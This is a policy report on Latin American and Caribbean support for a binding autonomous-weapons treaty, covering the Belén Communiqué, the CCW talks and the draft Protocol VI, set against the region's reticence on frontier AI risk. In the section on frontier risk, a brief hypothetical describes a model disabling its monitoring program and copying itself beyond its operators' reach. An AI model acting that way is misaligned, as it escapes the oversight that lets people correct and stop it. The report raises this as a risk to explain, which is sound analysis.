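# Latin American support for an autonomous weapons treaty and reticence on frontier AI risk

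## Autonomous weapons, frontier risk and the forums that deal with them

In February 2023, governments from across Latin America and the Caribbean met in Costa Rica and endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which calls for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention. Most Latin American governments have asked for such a treaty since then. They have asked for much less to address the risk that the most capable AI models might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. The difference is puzzling because both dangers involve a possible loss of human control over a machine, and both require governments to decide whether to restrain a technology before the worst harm occurs. It may be due partly to the nature of the two dangers and partly to the forums where governments discuss them.

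### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. UN documents often call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, movement, shape or radar signals, and software compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

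The Harpy, a munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, works this way. Operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, uses the example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) to show that people decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets and set how close a match must be, while the machine selects the particular radar.

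That sequence does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions, like the Harpy, and the close-in defences that shoot down incoming missiles. Armed forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with a supervisor who can call off the attack. The ICRC sees those constraints loosening.

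Reports about whether autonomous weapons are in use can therefore seem to conflict. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) treats them as already here and spreading. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones. The experts' statement can only hold for newer systems, because anti-personnel mines fit the ICRC's definition and have killed people for generations.

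A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, because a human operator chooses the target and fires. An older ICRC information sheet made this distinction, and noted that such a drone may still have an autopilot and navigate by itself. Locking on to a target that a person has already picked does not make a weapon autonomous either. The definition depends on how the weapon works, so a change of software could make the same drone an autonomous weapon. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, its adviser Neil Davison describes military interest in converting remotely controlled armed drones into autonomous weapons.

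AI that only recommends targets is also outside the definition. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that US forces used in the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, ranks targets, and proposes which unit should strike and with what weapon. Officers supposedly review every target before anyone orders a strike. By the White House's count, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London policy institute, fears that approval could become a formality as people come to rely on the machine. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover this use of AI, although the worry about it is much the same.

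Diplomats have argued for years over the exact wording of a definition of autonomous weapons. Much of the argument takes place in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), whose chair keeps an evolving draft. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", the description also covers systems that only injure people or destroy objects. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. The verbs matter because a state might claim that its weapon falls outside the definition if a human contributes, even nominally, to one of the three tasks.

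In September 2026, at the group's last session before the November review conference, the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he also distinguished between a general category of targets and a particular formation that the attackers have themselves identified. A weapon that selects its own targets within a category remains an autonomous weapon, even if people chose the category.

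Few governments want to ban everything the definition covers. The ICRC recommends prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. The December draft also combines prohibitions with restrictions, but its prohibitions are narrower. They cover weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. The draft does not ban targeting people outright, but recommends that states restrict autonomous weapons to military objects.

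Both tiers are meant to preserve human control, for which there are two competing phrases. The Belén Communiqué uses "meaningful human control", which means a person must understand, limit and be able to stop the use of force. The expert group converged on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the GGE on LAWS draft, a state should limit how long, how widely and how often a weapon can strike on its own, keep it from significantly changing its mission parameters, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself.

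Lawyers disagree about how much the machine may decide within those limits. The ICRC holds that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, so the user must be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make would be lawful. Sari objects in his Lieber Institute article that the law requires an attacker to verify the specific object about to be hit, which is impossible before the weapon has found one. Unless the machine does part of the verifying, then, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and a treaty that bans some and regulates others would make no sense. This is a good argument against the strictest reading of human control, but it does not weaken the case for limits on where, when and against what such weapons operate.

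### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. Frontier risk is the risk that frontier models cause a catastrophe through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. For example, a criminal group might black out a city by having a model find flaws in the power grid's software and write programs to exploit them. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI raises a related concern, that AI in cyber operations could increase the scale of attacks and worsen their effects on civilian infrastructure.

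Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a model working for days on a company's computers could disable the monitoring program that would have interrupted its task, then copy itself to machines its operators cannot reach. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how far it could go before somebody stopped it.

The phrase "loss of human control" is common in both debates but refers to different problems. An autonomous weapon can work exactly as its designers intended and still leave its user unable to foresee whom it will strike. The fear about frontier models is that a system will act against the wishes of the people who built and run it, and that they will be unable to correct it.

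Autonomous weapons and frontier AI risk overlap. Klare reports that Maven gained a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024, and that commanders could use the combined system to generate and rank lists of targets. The US military has since barred Anthropic because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and other suppliers. But a weapon can be autonomous without using AI, as a landmine is, and a model could help someone black out a city without controlling a weapon.

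### Treaty bodies and AI summits

Talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly in UN bodies that any state can join. The first is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and meets in Geneva. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the convention itself contains general provisions, and its annexed protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. The fourth of the five protocols so far banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite it as a model.

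CCW parties take decisions by consensus, so one objecting state can block any decision. ABC News reported that at the November 2026 review conference they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Consensus has some merit, since an agreement reached that way has at least the acquiescence of the countries that build the weapons. It also suits governments that want no agreement. In a September 2026 statement to the expert group, Türkiye defended the consensus rule and opposed a legally binding instrument.

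The Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed drafting. CCW parties set it up after informal meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016, and it first met in 2017. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states outside the CCW, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may attend as well as the parties. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* reproduces the group's mandate for 2026, which was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed governments to work on a common text even though some wanted a treaty, some wanted a political declaration, and others held that existing law was enough.

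The other UN body is the General Assembly in New York, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopts draft resolutions by majority vote and sends them to the full Assembly, which votes again. No state has a veto, so a majority that fails in Geneva can still pass a resolution in New York, though the resolution has less legal force.

A protocol is a treaty and binds only the states that consent to it. Even members of the parent convention, the CCW, may stay out. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* shows that by March 2025 only 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. A General Assembly resolution on disarmament is a recommendation, so a government that ignores it breaks no law. Such resolutions typically use verbs like "welcomes" and "calls upon", as the UN General Assembly's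 2023 resolution on the CCW, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, does.

Resolutions can still lead to law, because the Assembly can vote to convene a treaty conference, as it did in 2016 for what became the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear-armed states did not take part, and the treaty does not bind them. A vote on autonomous weapons could likewise produce a treaty that the leading military powers never join.

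A declaration is also weaker than a treaty because it is only a political promise, and a state that breaks it damages its reputation. Governments that endorsed the Belén Communiqué, for example, promised to work for a treaty but took on no legal duty about the weapons themselves. Strong wording does not make a text legally binding either. In September 2026, Türkiye said it was ready to accept the expert group's elements on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations and that each "must" only restated duties a state already had.

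Governments have addressed frontier risk mainly at a separate series of AI summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later ones were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits have no underlying treaty, fixed membership or voting rule. The host invites governments, companies and researchers, and the governments that agree sign a non-binding declaration. If a Latin American government's name is missing from a declaration, it may have declined to sign or may not have attended. Silence at the General Assembly is better evidence of a choice, because every member can speak and vote there.

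### The states concerned

In this report, Latin America means the nineteen Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking states of the Americas: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela. Caribbean states outside this group also endorsed the Belén Communiqué. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted more than 30 endorsing governments, and the United Nations Association of the UK (UNA-UK) puts the number at 33.

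The Caribbean states of the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize and Dominica are absent from UNODA's list of CCW parties. They may attend the expert group in Geneva, but they have no say in the consensus that decides whether a protocol goes ahead. In the General Assembly, each has the same vote as Brazil or the United States.

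## What the Belén Communiqué says and how it was repeated

On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Belén de Heredia, a town near San José. It was the first regional meeting on the subject hosted by any country, and it gave those Caribbean governments and the rest of the region a place to discuss these weapons outside Geneva. Costa Rica held it in partnership with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

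The Geneva talks had stalled. In *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, published by Just Security, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch write that the last substantive agreement there came in 2019, when CCW parties adopted some guiding principles. They blame a handful of military powers, Russia in particular, for blocking every move towards negotiations since 2021.

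Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 non-governmental organisations, held a global meeting in Costa Rica just before the governments arrived, according to *Stop Killer Robots global meeting showcases campaigns strength* by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. At the closing session, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, Costa Rica's vice minister of multilateral affairs, told the campaigners, "We cannot wait any longer," Human Rights Watch reported.

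Nearly every government in Latin America and the Caribbean sent a delegation to the conference. Thirteen states from elsewhere observed: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Switzerland, and the two leading opponents of a treaty, Russia and the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke by video. Max Tegmark attended for the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns about both autonomous weapons and advanced AI, according to its *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023).

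Some speakers asked for specific rules. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* (2023), Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the ICRC's president, urged the delegates to commit to a treaty with the bans and limits that her organisation recommends. In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2023) proposed a similar treaty that would cover policing as well as war.

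### The text, clause by clause

The communiqué gives the governments' reasons in a preamble and then lists actions. It opens with a broad warning that emerging technologies endanger peace between states and make people's future role in war unclear. According to the summary in The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*, the governments then say that nobody can fully assess the ethical, legal, humanitarian and security implications without a holistic understanding of how autonomy affects human control.

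A government that wanted more years of study could have used that clause, but the preamble also says that the international community must respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework". That put the region at odds with the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) records that in 2021 the United States said existing humanitarian law was enough if properly applied at home.

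The governments call it "paramount" to maintain meaningful human control, and they give two reasons. The first is to prevent the further dehumanisation of war. Docherty had explained in her speech that a machine that picks out people by weight or body heat treats them as data points and cannot understand the value of a life. The second is to keep individuals accountable and states responsible. A court can hardly convict an operator of a war crime if the operator could not have predicted what the weapon would do, and there are many obstacles to suing the manufacturer, so no one may have to answer for an unlawful death.

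The preamble also invokes the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare and is named after Fyodor Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause keeps civilians and fighters under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. A government therefore cannot argue that a new weapon is lawful merely because no treaty mentions it.

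Lawyers disagree about how much more the clause does. Some think a weapon can be unlawful solely because it offends the public conscience, while others think the clause only restates that customary law still applies. A treaty would make the dispute less important. The Ibero-American communiqué of March 2023, which follows the Belén text closely, cites humanity and public conscience as a basis for new prohibitions and regulations. Lawyers on either side of the dispute can accept that argument.

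The rest of the preamble covers Latin America's record. The region's governments had taken an active part in the expert group, where some had proposed a draft Protocol VI to the CCW, and some had joined a 70-state statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in October 2022. The preamble also cites the 2014 proclamation of the region as a zone of peace by the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC).

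The governments' central commitment is to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons systems. They also promise to actively advance common positions and to keep working with international organisations, civil society and academics. They agree to continue talking among themselves to develop recommendations that they could promote in the CCW and in "other multilateral fora".

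Some delegations seem to have brought much of this language with them. Andina's *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023), published on the second day of the conference, describes Peru's aim as the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The conference adopted almost the same wording.

The reference to other forums meant the governments were not tying themselves to the CCW's consensus rule. Docherty and Wareham report that Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago, among others, welcomed the possibility of action at the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Some campaigners overstated what the clause says. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums", and the Future of Life Institute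 wrote that the conference was gradually sidelining Geneva.

But the governments had named the CCW first, and they still supported it. A Brazilian ambassador, Flávio Damico, chaired its expert group, which was due to meet again on 6 March. Varella (2023) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1* that Mexico and Uruguay both supported his work at an online consultation three days before the Belén conference. The British disarmament group Article 36 gives a more accurate description in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), crediting the communiqué with normalising political work outside the CCW and bringing in Caribbean states that have no seat there.

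### What the governments left out

The communiqué does not define an autonomous weapon or explain what makes human control meaningful, though Docherty had offered the delegates both. Her definition covered systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing. Her account of control required an operator who understands the system, technology that behaves predictably, and limits on where and for how long the system operates.

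The governments also did not name any weapon they wanted to prohibit. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023) infers from the word "prohibitions" that the signatories want to ban systems that target humans. Many of them probably do, but the communiqué commits them only to prohibitions of some kind.

The communiqué also sets no venue or timetable. Its only word about timing is "urgent," although Docherty had told the delegates that like-minded states could negotiate a strong treaty in 15 months or less.

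These gaps probably made the text easier to adopt. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019) had listed 29 countries that wanted a ban on "killer robots", and at least twelve of them were Latin American. The communiqué promised both prohibitions and regulations, so it could satisfy those governments as well as any that preferred to restrict most autonomous weapons and ban only a few. But a government could keep every promise in it without ever supporting any particular prohibition.

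The communiqué also deals only with weapons. Its opening clause refers broadly to "emerging technologies", but every commitment that follows concerns autonomy in weapons systems. The conference met less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, when few governments had a position on the dangers of general-purpose models. The communiqué is therefore poor evidence of what its supporters thought about frontier risk.

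### How many states endorsed it

Sources differ on the number of supporters. *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), a statement by New Zealand campaigners published on Scoop, lists 29 Latin American and Caribbean states that took part but attributes the call to 33. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023) reports that representatives of 33 countries attended the conference.

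The ICRC has used three figures. In March it told the expert group "more than thirty States", in a statement titled *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023). Its president later said 33, in a speech that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*. After the group's May session, the ICRC said 32 in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2023).

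Latin America and the Caribbean have exactly 33 independent states, all members of CELAC. The four missing from the New Zealand list are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Perhaps they endorsed the text without attending, or perhaps someone counted every state because the communiqué was written in the region's name. Even "more than thirty" is higher than 29, so either the list of participants is incomplete or some governments endorsed the communiqué without attending.

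The doubt affects only Nicaragua among the nineteen Latin American states. Human Rights Watch had already listed Nicaragua in 2019 as a country that wanted a ban, so its general position does not depend on how the doubt is resolved.

Endorsing the Belén Communiqué required little of states. Amnesty International wrote of a "signing", while the Harvard clinic uses the word "adopt" for what the participating states did at the end of the conference. Either way, no parliament had to ratify the text. Peru's representatives were two diplomats, and the Ibero-American communiqué says that "delegates" of the region recognised the Belén text. The text shows what foreign ministries were willing to say together in February 2023, but not how much effort each would later put into a treaty or whether a new government would keep to the position.

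### The American declaration and the Hague call to action

Two other international texts on military AI had appeared on 16 February 2023, a week before the conference. The United States proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which the State Department described as non-binding guidelines on best practice. The Netherlands issued a "call to action" at the end of a conference in The Hague that it had organised with South Korea. By the Dutch count, 57 countries endorsed the call.

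Neither text calls for new law. The American one states that military use of AI should be ethical and responsible and should enhance international security, but it recommends no prohibitions. The Hague call invites states to develop national frameworks and principles. It also warns that armed forces may fall behind their rivals if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause inadvertent harm if they adopt it without enough testing. The Belén Communiqué presents the spread of autonomous weapons as the danger and contains no warning about acquiring them too late.

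Docherty and Wareham judge the Belén text "significantly stronger" than the other two, and the Future of Life Institute ranks the American commitments among the weakest of all the non-binding proposals. All of them were campaigning for a treaty, and they are right if the texts are judged as steps towards one. The American and Dutch texts are broader, however, because they cover military AI in general, including programs like Maven that only recommend targets. They were also easier for countries that build such systems to accept, since they allow development to continue.

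The United States was willing to discuss which autonomous weapons no one should use, but it did not want a new treaty on them. At the online consultation of 20 February, it suggested that the expert group organise its discussions around four themes, including prohibitions and regulations. Varella, who follows the talks for the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, was surprised that the American delegation did not mention its own declaration of four days earlier, which contains no prohibitions.

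A Latin American government could take an interest in both approaches. Panama took part in the Belén conference, and its foreign ministry later published a Spanish translation of the American text, *Declaración política uso responsable de inteligencia artificial y autonomía* (2024), on its website. Publishing a translation is not an endorsement, but a state can accept voluntary guidelines for now and also ask for a treaty.

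### The texts that followed

The Belén Communiqué was first repeated within a month, at a higher level of government. On 25 March 2023 the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American countries (the nineteen Latin American states plus Spain, Portugal and Andorra) met in Santo Domingo and issued the Ibero-American Summit's *Comunicado especial sobre o impacto social e humanitário das armas autônomas* (2023). Much of it reproduces the Belén text, and it introduces its list of actions as an echo of that document. The ICRC went a little further, reporting that the summit had "endorsed" the Belén Communiqué.

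The Belén text calls for "urgent negotiation", while the Ibero-American one calls only for negotiation. The Ibero-American text also leaves out "urgent" when it summarises what the delegates had agreed in Belén, and it gives no reason for the omission. The omission has no legal effect and was easy to miss. A memorandum by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2023), the world organisation of national parliaments, later cited both documents as stressing the urgency of a treaty.

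Other changes broadened the text. The Belén governments wanted human control in order to preserve the accountability of individuals and the responsibility of states. The Ibero-American leaders added non-state armed groups and the human rights of victims. They also added human rights law to the main call, where the Belén text mentions only international law, humanitarian law and ethics. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. When police use force against a suspect in peacetime, human rights law applies, and it permits killing only as a last resort. Gangs and guerrillas do much of the killing in the region, and governments send police and soldiers after them, so adding armed groups and human rights law brings the treaty closer to dangers that people already face.

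Three more texts followed that year: a resolution of the Organization of American States (OAS) General Assembly, a communiqué of the Central American Integration System (SICA) and a resolution of the Central American Parliament (PARLACEN). In *Regulating autonomous weapons caribbean states have important role play*, the ICRC's director for the Americas cited all three as signs of the region's commitment and leadership. He did not quote them, and they do not carry equal weight.

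The United States is a member of the OAS, so any OAS text on autonomous weapons has to pass through an assembly that includes the treaty's most powerful opponent in the hemisphere. SICA's members are the governments of the six Spanish-speaking Central American states, Belize and the Dominican Republic. PARLACEN is an elected regional parliament whose resolutions do not bind governments, and Costa Rica, which started the process, does not belong to it. The three texts show that the subject had reached most of the region's institutions within months. Listing them together is not enough to show that they are three further calls for a treaty on the same terms as Belén.

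Campaigners continued to lobby at the OAS. TEDIC, a digital-rights organisation in Paraguay, describes in *Re(x)sisting digital dehumanization* how it held exhibitions around an OAS General Assembly to persuade Latin American governments to regulate autonomous weapons. Each drew more than 300 people. At the civil society fair, TEDIC met a manager from FUNPADEM, which had helped convene the Belén conference.

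The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), which has fifteen members, held its own conference in Port of Spain and adopted a declaration on 6 September 2023. Its agency for crime and security hosted the conference, and the declaration reflects that focus. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), it covers the diversion of autonomous weapons to criminals and terrorist groups, and the difficulties the weapons would create for law enforcement and border security. The Belén Communiqué had focused mainly on the law of war, but crime was a more pressing concern for small islands with few enemies and a serious problem of smuggled guns.

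CARICOM was also more specific about what a treaty should contain, naming weapons that it should prohibit, including those that apply force against people. The Future of Life Institute quotes the declaration as calling for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument, but the passages that Stop Killer Robots reproduces are milder. In these, the members "encourage the pursuit" of a treaty and agree to collaborate on "endeavours aimed at negotiating" one. Selective quotation could make the language seem either stronger or weaker than it was in February, so the proposed ban on weapons that target people is firmer evidence that CARICOM went further than Belén.

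The choice of forum also changed. The Belén governments had mentioned the CCW alongside other bodies. The Port of Spain declaration encourages work "within the UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums", which suits states that can vote in the General Assembly but not in Geneva.

Other regions followed the model, as Article 36 had predicted in March 2023 that they might. The Philippines, one of the observers in Costa Rica, held a meeting for Indo-Pacific countries in Manila in December 2023, and in April 2024 the West African bloc ECOWAS met in Sierra Leone and called for new legally binding rules. In March 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union's member parliaments adopted by consensus *El impacto social y humanitario de los sistemas de armas autónomos* (2024), a resolution whose opening repeats the Belén point about new questions over the role of humans in war. Stop Killer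 Robots' *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) credited such meetings with involving governments from outside the traditional arms control forums.

In a statement to the UN in April 2026, Costa Rica (2026) declared that no autonomous system should select or attack targets without human control that is "effective and verifiable". The requirement that control be verifiable goes beyond the 2023 Belén Communiqué, which has no provision for anyone to check. Checking is harder for autonomous weapons than for landmines, because an outsider can see whether an army owns landmines, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software.

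## What Latin American states want prohibited and what they want regulated

Before endorsing the Belén Communiqué, several Latin American governments gave the expert group in Geneva much more detailed proposals. These follow the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the design and use of the rest. The governments disagree about which weapons to ban, especially those that fire on people.

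The shortest statement of the approach is Argentina and 22 other states' *Working paper* (2022), which nine Latin American governments co-sponsored. It would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can predict or control well enough to meet legal requirements. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use. Operators would also need enough information to supervise a weapon, and a way to intervene and deactivate it.

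The United States also claims to follow a two-tier approach, so the label alone is a poor guide to what a government wants. Its submission to *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's compilation of governments' views, defines the first tier as weapons that humanitarian law already forbids by their nature and the second as weapons whose use the law already limits. But most Latin American governments want to add rules to that law.

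### The draft Protocol VI

The region's most complete proposal is *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), a draft treaty that would become the sixth protocol to the CCW. Seven of its eleven sponsors are Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay. The others are Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone.

Article 1 applies the protocol to all emerging technologies in the area of autonomous weapons. It also protects every state's right to peaceful uses of new technology, including AI. Argentina explained in its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General that it did not want regulation to reserve the benefits of new technology for the most advanced countries.

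Article 2 defines an autonomous weapon system as one with autonomy in the "critical functions of selecting, targeting, and engaging", so that it applies force without human intervention. The definition does not include the word "lethal", so a weapon that only injures people would count. The article also defines meaningful human control as the amount of human judgement and intervention needed to keep people responsible for the use of force. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon effectively and deactivate it or abort its operation.

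Article 3 would prohibit states from developing, producing, possessing, acquiring, deploying, transferring or using an autonomous weapon only if the weapon meets two conditions. The first is that its autonomous functions are "designed to be used to conduct attacks outside meaningful human control". The second is that its use breaks humanitarian law or offends the public conscience, for example because the weapon cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, or a fighting soldier from one who has surrendered.

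Read literally, the ban covers only weapons that meet both conditions, so an army could keep a weapon that nobody controls, provided it struck only lawful targets. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, because they have consistently treated the loss of human control as a danger in itself.

Article 3 also sets duties for the weapons that remain legal. Each state would have to keep meaningful human control over them throughout their life cycle, and make sure they do not cause lasting environmental damage or rely on data that could perpetuate racial or gender bias. Each state would also need rules for registering and tracking them, so that investigators could hold commanders and manufacturers to account.

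Under Article 4, states would have to review the legality of any weapon they develop or modify. They would also have to review changes that come from a weapon's own learning, since a system could pass its review and then learn to behave differently. Article 5 requires risk assessments, protection against hacking, and measures to keep the weapons from terrorists and other armed groups. Article 6 requires each state to prevent and suppress violations on its territory. Article 7 provides for an annual conference and annual reports on compliance. There is no provision for inspections, so governments would largely have to trust each other's reports.

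The sponsors revised the draft in May 2023, and UNODA lists 14 sponsors of the new version, including Colombia, Peru and Palestine. According to their summary in the United Nations report, the revision has eight articles because regulations now have their own article. The ban also covers design, and it applies to any weapon that people cannot use with meaningful human control, including one whose behaviour they cannot predict, explain or trace. This seems to remove the problem with "and".

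The new article on regulations requires that people be able to limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. It also requires rigorous testing and limits on the complexity of a weapon's data processing, so that users can understand it. The sponsors took parts of this article from draft articles that the United States and six allies had submitted two months earlier, so governments that disagree about the need for a treaty evidently agree on many of the precautions armies should take.

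The revision may also have widened the protection for technology. In *The CCW Review Process Within Arms-Producers and Non-Producers*, Medeiros and Poty (2023) list the development, production, procurement, transfer and peaceful use of emerging technologies among the activities the revision protects. The region's governments have sought limits on weapons while trying to keep their own access to the underlying technology.

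Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined the original thirteen delegations, bringing the group to sixteen. All except Argentina and Uruguay put their names to the 2024 summary. Argentina, by then under President Javier Milei, sent its own submission. It recalled its part in the draft and still wanted meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions. But it also asked for a balance between defensive needs and humanitarian protection, and recommended political declarations and codes of conduct alongside binding rules. Argentina did not abandon the draft, but its endorsement was weaker than one would expect from the country listed first among the sponsors.

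### Where the governments differ

Six Latin American governments have individual submissions in the Secretary-General's report: Argentina, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico. Brazil and Chile appear only in joint submissions. Both submitted the Ibero-American communiqué with twenty other states, and Chile also co-signed the summary of the draft protocol. Brazil's and Chile's own positions are clearer from papers they submitted to the CCW.

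Mexico warns that too precise a definition could leave out future weapons and that a vague one could create grey areas. But it lists the use of AI to select targets and apply force as an essential element, so a mine or an older missile defence that follows fixed rules might fall outside its definition. The draft protocol does not require the use of AI. Mexico and Costa Rica both reject the word "lethal". Costa Rica argues that lethality depends more on how someone uses a weapon than on its design.

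Cuba divides the two tiers differently. It would ban the manufacture, possession and use of "fully autonomous" weapons and regulate "semi-autonomous" ones, which it says include drones. The rules would become stricter as autonomy and lethality increased. Cuba's proposal could therefore regulate remotely piloted drones, which fall outside the draft protocol's definition.

Chile and Mexico make the strictest safety demands in *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument to Address the Challenges Posed* (2022). They would ban weapons that people cannot control, that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and would require constant human supervision of the rest. They would have states refuse to authorise a new weapon if there might be "less than full certainty" about its reliability, its effects and the limits on its targets,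 a test that few weapons of any kind would pass if applied literally.

Chile and Mexico justify this caution on the grounds that the risks in life-and-death decisions are large and irreversible. They argue that a prohibition avoids a risk altogether, while regulation can only make it less likely or less harmful. They add that innovation and regulation need not conflict.

Weapons that target people are the hardest issue. Human Rights Watch (2021) records that an informal Group of Ten, seven of them Latin American, wanted a protocol to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons as well as fully autonomous ones. Eight of those ten states are listed on the cover of the 2022 draft, but neither that draft nor Mexico's 2024 submission contains a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The clearest call for one from the wider region is in the declaration that CARICOM, the Caribbean bloc, adopted in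 September 2023.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would matter because a weapon can target people even under close human control. Costa Rica comes close to asking for one. In its submission, it calls leaving life-and-death decisions to machines unacceptable because machines reduce human beings to data. That argument applies to any autonomous weapon that fires at people, even a well-supervised one, but the prohibition Costa Rica requests covers only weapons without meaningful human control.

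The proposals are also vague about police use of autonomous weapons. The CCW concerns armed conflict, so a protocol to it would not normally govern policing in peacetime. Costa Rica, Mexico and the sponsors of the draft protocol all want human rights law to shape a treaty, but none proposes a specific rule on what police may use. Costa Rica is more worried that drug traffickers could use autonomous weapons to guard shipments, control territory and attack police officers. That danger calls mainly for measures against diversion and hacking.

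Latin American states disagree less about human control than their wording suggests. Brazil's *Working paper* (2025) welcomes the expert group's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and describes the rolling text as a sound basis for negotiating a binding instrument. Mexico and Costa Rica prefer "meaningful human control". The sponsors of the draft protocol used both in 2024, writing that context-based judgement and control are essential and concluding that meaningful human control must leave a person able to judge an attack's effects legally and morally.

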